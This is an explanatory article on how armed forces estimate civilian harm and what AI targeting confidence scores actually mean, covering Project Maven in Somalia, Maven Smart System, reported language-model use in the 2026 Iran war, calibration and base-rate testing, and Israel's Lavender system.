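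The 2018 study said the method might overestimate casualties in some situations, and argued that correcting any overestimate would give commanders more freedom to act. Lewis was more certain about strikes on buildings, telling Defense Daily that they showed a systematic problem of civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when the strikes were approved.

### How forces count the harm afterwards

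Staff compare images from before and after a strike, watch the video, and review any reports that civilians were hurt. Video from above shows a collapsed roof but not the people underneath, so a force that relies on it will tend to undercount deaths in buildings. Outside organisations work from local news, social media and interviews. They can find deaths that aircraft sensors miss, but can also mistake a fighter for a civilian or blame the wrong air force.

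The two approaches produce very different totals. In Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition accepted responsibility for 1,417 civilian deaths, while Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, estimated at least 8,300. If its minimum is right, the coalition acknowledged about one death in six. The gap is wider for Somalia, where Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths between 91 and 167, and US forces have confirmed five. The Airwars range covers likely US actions as well as declared ones, which could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

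Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) accepts responsibility only if a preponderance of the evidence supports it, meaning that a US attack more probably than not caused the harm. It applied this test to reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, in November 2025. AFRICOM confirmed carrying out strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November, but found too little evidence to link them to the deaths. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera, the command did not say whether it had interviewed survivors, relatives or hospital staff.

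AFRICOM may have been right. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there between 16 and 18 November, but these came from a mix of ground fighting and air strikes, and the data do not show who caused each one. Still, a finding that harm was "not established" does not mean there was none. If analysts later record Jamaame as a strike without civilian casualties, they will be treating missing evidence as proof that the estimate was right.

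Some reports of civilian harm never lead to an acknowledgement. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that AFRICOM tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. At the time, the command acknowledged no civilian casualties for the whole year, although it has since revised some of its findings on Somalia.

Acknowledging a death does not necessarily lead the military to change its method either. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 drone strike in Somalia, which accepted that a woman and a child had died but found that personnel had followed standard procedures. That finding may be enough for a disciplinary case, but anyone trying to improve the procedures should start from it, because it means that civilians died even though personnel followed them.

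### What remains of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon began to address these weaknesses in 2022 with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Under the plan, it would place specialists in the commands, make assessments more consistent, and create a centre where the services could collect and share lessons. In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department moved to close the offices doing this work, although Congress had written the centre into law.

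AFRICOM still assesses some individual reports, as the Jamaame case shows, but it now publishes less. In spring 2025 it stopped giving reporters its casualty assessments, calling this temporary while the new administration settled its policy. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center noted that the pause made independent checks essentially impossible. More than a year later, the command's statements after strikes still contained no casualty assessments, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

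The number of strikes rose over the same period. AFRICOM counted 84 in Somalia by September 2026, and Long War Journal recorded at least 132 during 2025. These strikes would be a large sample for testing the estimates, but outsiders have neither the estimates nor the military's assessment of the results.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Somalia is also the subject of an early attempt to find out whether AI in targeting has changed the harm to civilians. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept jointly published an analysis by the journalist Namir Shabibi of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that trained software to detect people and vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before the software arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia with the two years after. It dates the arrival to December 2017, based on a book by the journalist Katrina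 Manson. The first three rows below are the Airwars figures as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
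| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because the US carried out more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly to civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect the higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but this could easily be chance because the numbers are small, with about nine harmful strikes in the first period and a little over thirty in the second.

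Other things changed around the same time. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this had made a huge difference, because US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shabibi also notes that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules, which makes it even harder to isolate the software's effect.

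Maven's effect on civilian harm is hard to judge, mainly because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes involved it. Shabibi finds no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but accepts that nobody can establish its role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures can't settle this disagreement, but they are evidence against any claim that civilian harm fell after the software arrived.

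Manson's reporting gives some reason to doubt the early software itself. Bot Mutiny reports that she found the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

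### Where software could fill the gaps

Four years before the Somalia analysis, Lewis and Ilachinski argued that armed forces should also use AI to protect civilians. Several of their proposals directly address what the estimate leaves out.

To account for passers-by, they suggest software that monitors the area around a target and sends an alert when more people appear, since operators concentrating on the target can miss them. To catch outdated estimates, a program could compare the images used for the estimate with those taken just before the attack. It might detect extra vehicles beside a building, which could mean that more people are inside. In the invented case, that could prompt someone to recalculate the expected casualties in the house next door.

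Another program could warn operators that they are no longer tracking the same vehicle, for example after a civilian car and an enemy one have crossed paths. This is one of the few proposals that deal with misidentification. The fourth would look for a red cross, a red crescent or another protective symbol that people had overlooked. The Australian armed forces have tested this in field experiments. An enemy may misuse a symbol, so it does not prove that a place is protected, but an alert would at least make somebody check.

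These functions use existing techniques. Lewis and Ilachinski found that the functions might have helped to avert a US drone strike that killed civilians in Kabul, but they made that judgement after the event and about a single case. They present their report as a first step, and their proposals would need testing for missed people and false alarms before a commander could rely on them.

Shabibi describes an incident that shows why detecting people is not enough. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is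 true, the software detected civilians who had entered the area, which is the function described in CNA's first proposal, but the people using it treated their vehicle as a threat.

CNA's proposals would still leave some factors out of the estimate. A camera cannot show how much explosive is stored in a factory or whether a bomb's guidance will fail. Lewis and Ilachinski doubted that militaries would build the proposed tools. In 2022 they saw no sign of militaries seeking equipment to protect civilians.

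## Where a confidence score comes from and what it refers to

A confidence score such as the 0.94 for the invented building could come from a detector that labels objects in images, a model that rates people, a program that combines several sources, or a large language model, the type of software behind chatbots. The score refers to a different claim in each case, usually a narrower one than the commander needs.

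### Detecting objects in images

A detector is a neural network that developers train on pictures people have already labelled. The encyclopedia entry *Project Maven* puts the Pentagon programme's training set at 4 million images or more of military objects such as warships. Given a new picture, the network draws boxes around possible objects and calculates a raw output for each class it knows. These raw outputs can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

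**Score for a class = e^(its raw output) ÷ the sum of e^(raw output) over all classes**

Suppose a detector has only three labels, "launcher", "lorry" and "bus", and its raw outputs for one vehicle are 5, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these outputs are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which total 156.8. The score for "launcher" is 148.4 ÷ 156.8, or 0.95.

The result depends only on the gaps between the raw outputs. Outputs of 1, −2 and −4 would also give 0.95, even if the vehicle didn't look much like any of the three classes. The scores for "launcher", "lorry" and "bus" must add up to 1 even when the vehicle is a fuel tanker. Kitware (2024), an American computer-vision company, warns that most methods either put an unfamiliar object into a class they were trained on or miss it, and that a low class score does not reliably show that an object is unfamiliar.

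Some detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low. Developers can also run several versions of a network and measure how much their outputs differ. Both methods help, but versions trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake.

The detector's score refers to the claim that the object in this box, in this image, belongs to the class the labellers called "launcher". The score doesn't cover whose launcher it is, whether it is a decoy, or where it is now. Identifying a truck is even further from identifying a military objective, since most trucks are civilian. For the invented building, the developers would have needed pictures of known command posts, and the 0.94 would measure how closely the building's roof, antennas and parked vehicles resemble those in the pictures.

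Other image software detects changes. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional account of a strike, built around technology that armed forces already use. It begins with a program that flags twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A high score from such a program would mean that the site looks different from usual, which could also be true of a food distribution point.

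### Rating people

To build a system that scores people, developers start with a list of known members of an armed group and a comparison list of other people. They collect the same data on everyone, such as phone calls, online contacts and movements. The model learns which patterns separate the two lists and uses them to score new people. One common design, the random forest, consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. If 70 of 100 trees classify someone as a member, the score is 0.7.

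In the Airwars story, the system rates residents from 1 to 10 and classifies anyone who scores 7 or more as a member of the opposing army. A 30-year-old named Christo scores 7. About 20 per cent of his Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook connections are members, he has called members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near a major base three times. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips some of it.

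Data that fit a soldier can also fit a soldier's brother or a man who delivers bread to the base. The score refers to the claim that a person's data resemble those of the people on the members' list, so it depends on who compiled that list. If the list includes an organisation's clerks and police officers, the model will tend to give people in those jobs high scores. Who compiled the list also matters for Israel's Lavender, which ranks people by inferred threat.

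The data may not come from Christo. In the story, the software links an intercepted message to him because the phone's SIM card is registered in his name, though a cousin could be carrying the phone. Because of the cut-off at seven, the next person in the chain may see only the word "member" and not the remaining doubt.

### Combining several sources

A fusion system combines reports from different sensors and databases. It first determines which records describe the same thing, for example whether a radar signal came from the vehicle in a photograph. It then calculates how much each record should change the overall probability.

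A simple method uses odds. Suppose that, before any reports arrive, the chance that a building is a command post is 1 in 10, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each report is nine times as likely to appear if the building is a command post as if it is not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by nine:

- One report brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent.
- Two reports bring them to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.
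- Three reports bring them to 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent.

But the three reports may be a drone image, an analyst's note about that image, and a chatbot's summary of the note. In that case there is only one piece of evidence, and a program that treats the reports as independent will show 99 per cent when the right figure is 50.

This can easily happen in a large system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites reporting by Katrina Manson that the US command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024. That figure does not show how many of the sources were independent. A careful program would record where each item came from and count each origin once. A commander can check for this by asking how many separate observations support the label, and who or what made them.

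Separate observations can also share an error. A good decoy may have the shape of a launcher and give off the right heat, so two different sensors can agree and both be wrong. A fusion system scores how well a set of records, taken together, fits a target such as a command post, on the assumption that it has correctly matched the records and accounted for how they are related.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

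The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one, which the model can give in words such as "very likely" or as a percentage. It produces this answer as it does the rest of its text, by predicting which words are likely to follow, so if it answers "90 per cent" to a question about a building, the figure need not come from any calculation about that building.

Software can also read the probabilities the model gave the words of its answer. These depend partly on the choice of wording. If the model gives "command post" a probability of 0.6 and "headquarters" 0.3, it has split the probability between two names for much the same thing, and someone would have to add the two figures together.

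A third method is to ask the model the same question many times. If 17 of 20 answers are "command post", the score is 0.85. This measures how consistently the model answers from the material it has. If that material is an outdated report, all 20 answers could agree and be wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes confidence estimation for language models as an open area of research, with word probabilities and repeated sampling as promising methods. It distinguishes calibration (whether scores match the share of correct answers) from metacognitive sensitivity (whether correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones). A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and reports "80 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help find the 20 mistakes.

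Li and Steyvers measure sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a result of 0.5 is no better than chance. On standard language tests, they found that sensitivity varied widely between language models and didn't closely follow accuracy. A force that buys the model with the best test results could therefore get one whose scores are worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Developers can often correct poor calibration by adjusting the scores, but to improve sensitivity they usually have to change the model or its training.

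These tests used general questions rather than questions about intelligence reports, so they don't measure how reliable a model is in targeting. But they do show that one model's record is a poor guide to another's, which matters when a military replaces the model inside its software.

Confident wording may also influence readers more than a number does. In the opinion piece *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, editor Brian Daitzman argues that fluent text can make a guess look like an assessment. If a summary describes a building as "almost certainly" a command post, the reader needs to know whether the original report used those words or the model added them.

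### From the scored claim to the claim the commander needs

| System | What the number refers to | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image detector | The object in this image fits a class | Whose it is, and whether it is still there |
| Rating of people | This person's data resemble those of listed members | Whether he is a member, and what he does |
| Fusion system | The records together fit a description | Whether the records are independent and describe the same thing |
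| Language model | The model's stated certainty, its choice of words or its consistency | Whether the material it read is true and current |

Suppose the commander wants to attack a missile launcher that a detector found in an image. The claim that matters is "this is an enemy launcher and it is still there". It has three parts, each with its own probability:

- The chance that the object is a launcher is 0.95.
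- If it is a launcher, the chance that it belongs to the enemy is 0.90.
- If it is an enemy launcher, the chance that it is still there is 0.85.

**0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.73**

The screen may show 0.95, but the chance that the object is an enemy launcher and still in place is 0.73. In 100 such cases, about 5 objects would not be launchers, 9 or 10 would be launchers that do not belong to the enemy, and 13 would be enemy launchers that had moved, leaving 73 enemy launchers still in place.

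The multiplication is valid because each figure assumes that the earlier parts of the claim are true. If the three numbers had been estimated without reference to one another, the answer could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85, depending on how often the errors occurred together. The figures must also be actual probabilities, which only testing can establish. The detector supplies only the 0.95, so analysts have to estimate the other two from what they know about whose forces are in the area and how often launchers move.

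Breaking the claim into parts also shows which check would help most. If a better detector raised the first figure from 0.95 to 0.99, the total would rise only from 0.73 to 0.76. If a new image raised the chance that the launcher is still there from 0.85 to 0.98, the total would rise to 0.84. If the launcher has a 0.85 chance of staying put each hour, waiting three hours lowers the total to about 0.53, while the 0.95 on the screen stays the same.

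Even a total confidence score of 0.99 would not settle whether a truck or a house is legally a military objective, since it may be one only because of how the enemy uses it.

### When an analyst says "high confidence"

Intelligence analysts use the word "confidence" differently. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, US analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as "high", "moderate" or "low" according to the quality of their sources and reasoning. They express how likely something is separately, with "likely" meaning a chance of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. Under the directive, they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

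An analyst might judge that the invented building is likely to be a command post, but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one drone image. If an intercepted call and a reliable informant later support the judgement while another source contradicts it, the analyst might still say "likely", but with high confidence. The likelihood has hardly changed, but the next piece of information is less likely to overturn the judgement.

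A model's score of 0.94 has no separate measure of the strength of the evidence behind it, and could come from one blurred image or fifty clear ones. So a commander shouldn't treat an analyst's "high confidence" as 0.9 or a model's 0.94 as "high confidence", and should ask the analyst for both the likelihood and the reasons behind it.

Commanders and lawyers use a third vocabulary, in which an officer is "reasonably certain" that something is a lawful target. Before a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, staff told the officer with authority to approve it that they were more than reasonably certain the targeted car matched the threat they were tracking. The car belonged to an aid worker. The US Air Force's inspector general later found that the staff had misinterpreted the intelligence as it came in, partly because of confirmation bias.

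### What Maven Smart System shows its users

Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the best-documented American example of software that brings these kinds of output together. It shows intelligence, friendly forces and possible targets on a map. Every US combatant command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* lists enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles among the things the system can identify automatically.

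CSIS draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Manson's book to describe how a detection becomes a strike:

1. Computer-vision models search satellite images or live drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target.
2. A person reviews the label and validates it.
3. A user selects the detection and moves it into a targeting workflow.
4. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them, and the user compares them by measures such as time, distance and fuel.
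5. The user orders the strike and watches the result through the same system.

According to the *Project Maven* entry, blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the workflow in a Palantir video in March 2026. He said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

The person who validates the label in step 2 is the main safeguard against a wrong one. CSIS describes this review as quick and straightforward, and argues that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour. Its evidence mostly concerns speed. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSIS quotes an assessment which found that about 20 people in the corps could match the performance of a targeting cell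 from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. That is a large gain in output per person, but it doesn't show how often those 20 people accepted a wrong label.

Maven's early models could be useful despite their low accuracy. Lawfare's review of Manson's book recounts a live US raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Such a detector can help people decide where to look, but someone still has to find out what is there.

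No public evidence shows how Maven displays confidence scores, or whether its users see them. Published accounts mention the yellow box, but not a number beside it, the threshold score at which a box appears, or who sets that threshold. If there is no number, an object that scored 0.99 may look the same on the screen as one that barely passed the threshold.

Planet, a commercial satellite company, lets customers filter the display to show only detections with higher confidence scores. A design poster from the Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office (2022) proposed a "competency measure" for a different project, which would adjust the model's ordinary confidence for how well its training suited the task. For the invented building, such a measure could show that the model's training had included few towns like this one, which the 0.94 alone would not.

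### Language models in the 2026 Iran war

Maven's language models let staff question the system in ordinary English. NDTV reports that in Palantir's demonstrations, software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst asks a chatbot about it. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models could take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. A model used this way bases its answer on the detector's labels, so an answer that matches the labels is not independent evidence that they are correct.

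The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven from the first day. The public knows about the language models from official statements, one sworn statement and unnamed sources, and these support different conclusions.

Officials have confirmed heavy use in general terms. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, spoke of a "variety of advanced AI tools" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Stanley later told a conference that the operation had used Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word that a language model processes). The spokesperson said Maven could search intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action,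 but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. The token count doesn't show how the military used AI for targeting, because it also includes routine paperwork.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. That describes who gives final approval but leaves open how much a model had already shaped the list of targets.

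Stanley went further in a sworn statement in June. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's "frontier workflows" had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He credited a government version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with greatly increasing efficiency. A sworn statement carries more weight than a conference remark, but Stanley made this one in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, to argue that the military needed the centre. The statement did not identify any of the 2,000 targets, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*. Daitzman concludes that the public record does not establish that Grok selected targets, which seems right.

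It is also unclear which model did what. Before the sworn statement became public, CSIS reported that Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language-model functions up to then. The government had ended its contracts with Anthropic in late February, but according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), it acknowledged in March that forces were still using Claude in the war. Maven may have run Claude and Grok at different times or for different tasks.

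The most specific claims come from anonymous sources. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two of them told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets during preparations for the attack, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Lyngaas also cites multiple sources who said that Claude and similar tools had flagged potential targets for commanders. If they are right, the software did more than draft summaries, but outsiders can't tell which part of the work the language model did. A ranking by importance also doesn't measure certainty. A building could rank first because a command post there would matter a great deal, even if the evidence for one is weak.

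The same uncertainty surrounds the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, which O'Connor reports killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, and no public evidence shows that a model scored the school as a target. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the error was assuming that an old description of the site was still accurate, and a high score for matching that description would not have revealed the error.

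## Testing a confidence score before relying on it

To check whether a score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance, testers need images for which they know the answers. The images must be new to the model, because a model can do much better on images it trained on than on others. For the invented command post, the test set would have to include buildings whose use somebody had confirmed independently, for instance by capturing them, and many ordinary buildings that look like command posts.

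### Measuring calibration

Testers run the model on these images and sort its outputs into groups by score. In each group, they compare the average score with the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 labels:

| Score | Labels | Average score | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 and above | 200 | 0.95 | 156 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
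| 0.70 to 0.89 | 300 | 0.80 | 216 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 500 | 0.60 | 290 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

**(200 × 0.17 + 300 × 0.08 + 500 × 0.02) ÷ 1,000 = 0.068**

Researchers call this figure the expected calibration error, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Here it is only about 0.07, partly because half the labels are in the lowest group, where the model does well. A force is most likely to strike on the 200 labels in the top group, and more than one in five of those are wrong.

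Errors can also cancel out within a group. A detector might be overconfident about vehicles in towns and underconfident about vehicles in the desert, and still look well calibrated overall. Testers can check for this by splitting the results by terrain, sensor and target type, but the estimates are less certain for smaller groups. With 156 correct out of 200, the true rate probably lies between 0.72 and 0.83, so chance does not explain the gap. With 16 correct out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.92.

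Developers often correct the scores with Platt scaling. They fit an S-shaped curve to the test results and use it to convert each raw score into the rate at which detections with that score were correct. A raw 0.95 from this detector would then appear as roughly 0.78. Developers need to check the correction on new images, and it holds only for conditions like those of the test.

### Whether the right answers get the higher scores

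A model can have the metacognitive sensitivity that Li and Steyvers measured even if its calibration is bad. For example, a detector might give 0.99 to every correct label and 0.95 to every wrong one. The 0.95 would be badly wrong as a probability, because none of those labels is correct, but a user could remove every mistake by discarding labels that score below 0.97. Platt scaling can't improve sensitivity, because it leaves the scores in the same order.

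Li and Steyvers tested how much sensitivity helps the person using the model. They recruited 110 people online, showed them three-second animations of coloured dots, and asked which of four colours was the most common. An AI assistant then showed its answer and confidence, and the participants could change their answers. Without the AI's help, participants were right 55 per cent of the time.

Four groups had assistants that were right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants were correct 67 per cent of the time when the separation was no better than chance, and 78 per cent when it was almost perfect. A fifth group also reached 78 per cent, although its assistant was right only 55 per cent of the time, because that assistant's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

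The experiment's conditions were easier than those of war. Participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 rounds, so they could work out how far to trust the assistant's confidence, and every mistake was equally serious. In their mathematical model, Li and Steyvers also find that someone who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so sensitivity makes no difference to that person. But this assumes the person has to pick an answer. A commander with no independent evidence can decline to strike, so knowing which labels are doubtful still helps.

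### How rare the targets are

Even a good detector will produce mostly false positives if real targets are rare enough. Suppose a system examines 100,000 items, catches 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. The proportion of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the items it examines.

| Real targets among 100,000 items | Real targets flagged | Other things flagged | Share of flags that are right |
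| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8 per cent |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48 per cent |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91 per cent |

The system works equally well in all three rows. When only 1,000 items are real targets, it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,000, which is more than the number of targets it finds. A supplier could truthfully report that the system "detects 90 per cent of targets", and a buyer could easily take this to mean that 90 per cent of its flags are right.

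Overall accuracy can mislead even more. If 1,000 of the 100,000 items are real targets, a program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate, because it would classify the other 99,000 correctly, but it would miss every target.

The base rate affects calibration too, because testers usually include far more targets than a sensor would meet in the field. Suppose half the vehicles in a test are missile launchers, and that a score of 0.94 is perfectly calibrated there. In the field, only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher:

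- A probability of 0.94 means odds of 94 to 6, or about 15.7 to 1.
- The odds before looking at the image have fallen from 1 to 1 in the test to 1 to 99 in the field, so the 15.7 must be divided by 99.
- The result is odds of about 0.16 to 1, or a probability of 14 per cent.

This calculation assumes that launchers look the same in both places, as do other vehicles, and that only the mix has changed. Analysts have to estimate the mix from other intelligence or by checking a random sample of vehicles. If an informant has reported launchers on a particular road, the base rate there is higher than in the province as a whole. But once analysts have used the report to raise the base rate, they can't count it again as separate support for the label.

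### Where to set the threshold

A threshold turns a score into a decision to flag an item or leave it alone. The next table repeats the case of 1,000 real targets among 100,000 items and adds a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Real targets flagged | Real targets missed | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 600 | 400 | 99 | 86 per cent |
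| Middle | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48 per cent |
| Loose | 970 | 30 | 4,950 | 16 per cent |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 4,030 flags, of which only 70 are real targets. Loosening the threshold to meet a commander's request for more targets therefore adds about one real target for every 58 flags.

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, describes the same trade-off in facial recognition. She writes that the right threshold depends on how controlled the conditions are, whether a person supervises the system, and how sensitive the setting is. A loose threshold may suit a force deciding where to send a drone for a closer look, because a false positive wastes only some flying time, but it would be dangerous for choosing what to bomb.

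A force might also accept weaker evidence for more valuable targets. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes a former British army officer with Israeli military contacts, who claims that Israeli targeting officers accept a probability of about 80 per cent, though it might be 95 per cent for a low-value target and as low as 60 per cent for a high-value one. No other published account confirms these numbers. If they are right, and the scores are calibrated, four in ten strikes approved at 60 per cent would hit the wrong target.

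### Why a tested score can fail in use

A test measures how a model performs under particular conditions, and those conditions change in war. A detector trained in a desert may have learned to pick out dark shapes on pale ground, which will not help in a ploughed field. The accuracy of Maven's early models reportedly fell below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain. A new sensor can also lower accuracy, because a launcher that covers 60 pixels in one aircraft's camera might cover 15 in another's. Smoke and video compression remove still more detail.

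The enemy also adapts. If fighters switch from military lorries to delivery vans, the detector will miss them. If developers then retrain it to find vans, it will flag more civilian vans.

Decoys make a high score less reliable. Suppose a detector gives 100 objects a score above 0.9 and 95 of them are launchers. If the enemy then sets out 50 inflatable launchers that also score above 0.9, only 95 of the 150 high-scoring objects, or 63 per cent, will be real launchers. Raising the threshold may not help if the best decoys score as highly as real launchers.

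Sometimes the test is wrong because its "correct" answers were guesses. Suppose analysts labelled the test images as "launcher" or "not a launcher" and were right about 90 per cent of them. A model that agrees with the analysts on 95 per cent of the images could be right about anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent of them. If the same analysts also labelled the training images, the model may have learned their mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct answers.

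A force can catch some of these failures by retesting regularly. Testers would take a random sample of recent flags, ask people who cannot see the scores to establish what each object was, and compare the results with the original test. They would also sample items that the system did not flag, to find out what it misses. They should also retest whenever the place, sensor, threshold or definition of a target changes.

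Retesting depends on someone finding out what was really there. A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), found that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians its strikes had killed in Gaza, even when it reviewed the strikes. Eleven officers said this made it almost impossible to judge the accuracy of the model that estimated how many civilians were in a building. Testing a model that identifies targets would be difficult for the same reason.

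### Models that give several answers or none

One way to make uncertainty easier to see is conformal prediction, in which the model can return a list of possible labels instead of a single one. Developers set aside images whose correct labels are known and note the score the model gave the correct label in each. They choose a cut-off that about 95 per cent of those scores exceed. For a new image, the program lists every label whose score is above the cut-off.

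If the cut-off is 0.08 and a vehicle scores 0.81 for "launcher", 0.13 for "lorry" and 0.06 for "bus", the program returns "launcher or lorry". The commander can see that the vehicle may be a lorry. Over many images, the list should contain the correct label about 95 per cent of the time.

However, that 95 per cent is an average, so the list might include the right answer 99 per cent of the time for lorries and 70 per cent of the time for launchers. The figure also depends on the new images resembling the ones the developers set aside, so the change of terrain that makes a score unreliable can also make the list unreliable.

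A model can also abstain, giving no label when its score is too low and passing the image to a person. Testers then need to report both how many objects the model labels and how often those labels are right, for example that it labels 600 of 1,000 vehicles and is right about 95 per cent of those. If they reported only the second figure, a system that abstained on everything difficult would look excellent. Abstaining does not help with unfamiliar objects that the model scores highly.

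### The Lavender case

The most widely reported test of a targeting score comes from Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said the Lavender program rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

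In a book that did not name Lavender, the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, gave examples of characteristics that could raise a person's rating, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. It had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its widespread use. After that, the sources said, officers did not have to look at the underlying intelligence for suspected junior militants. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was a man, a check that would catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a civilian man.

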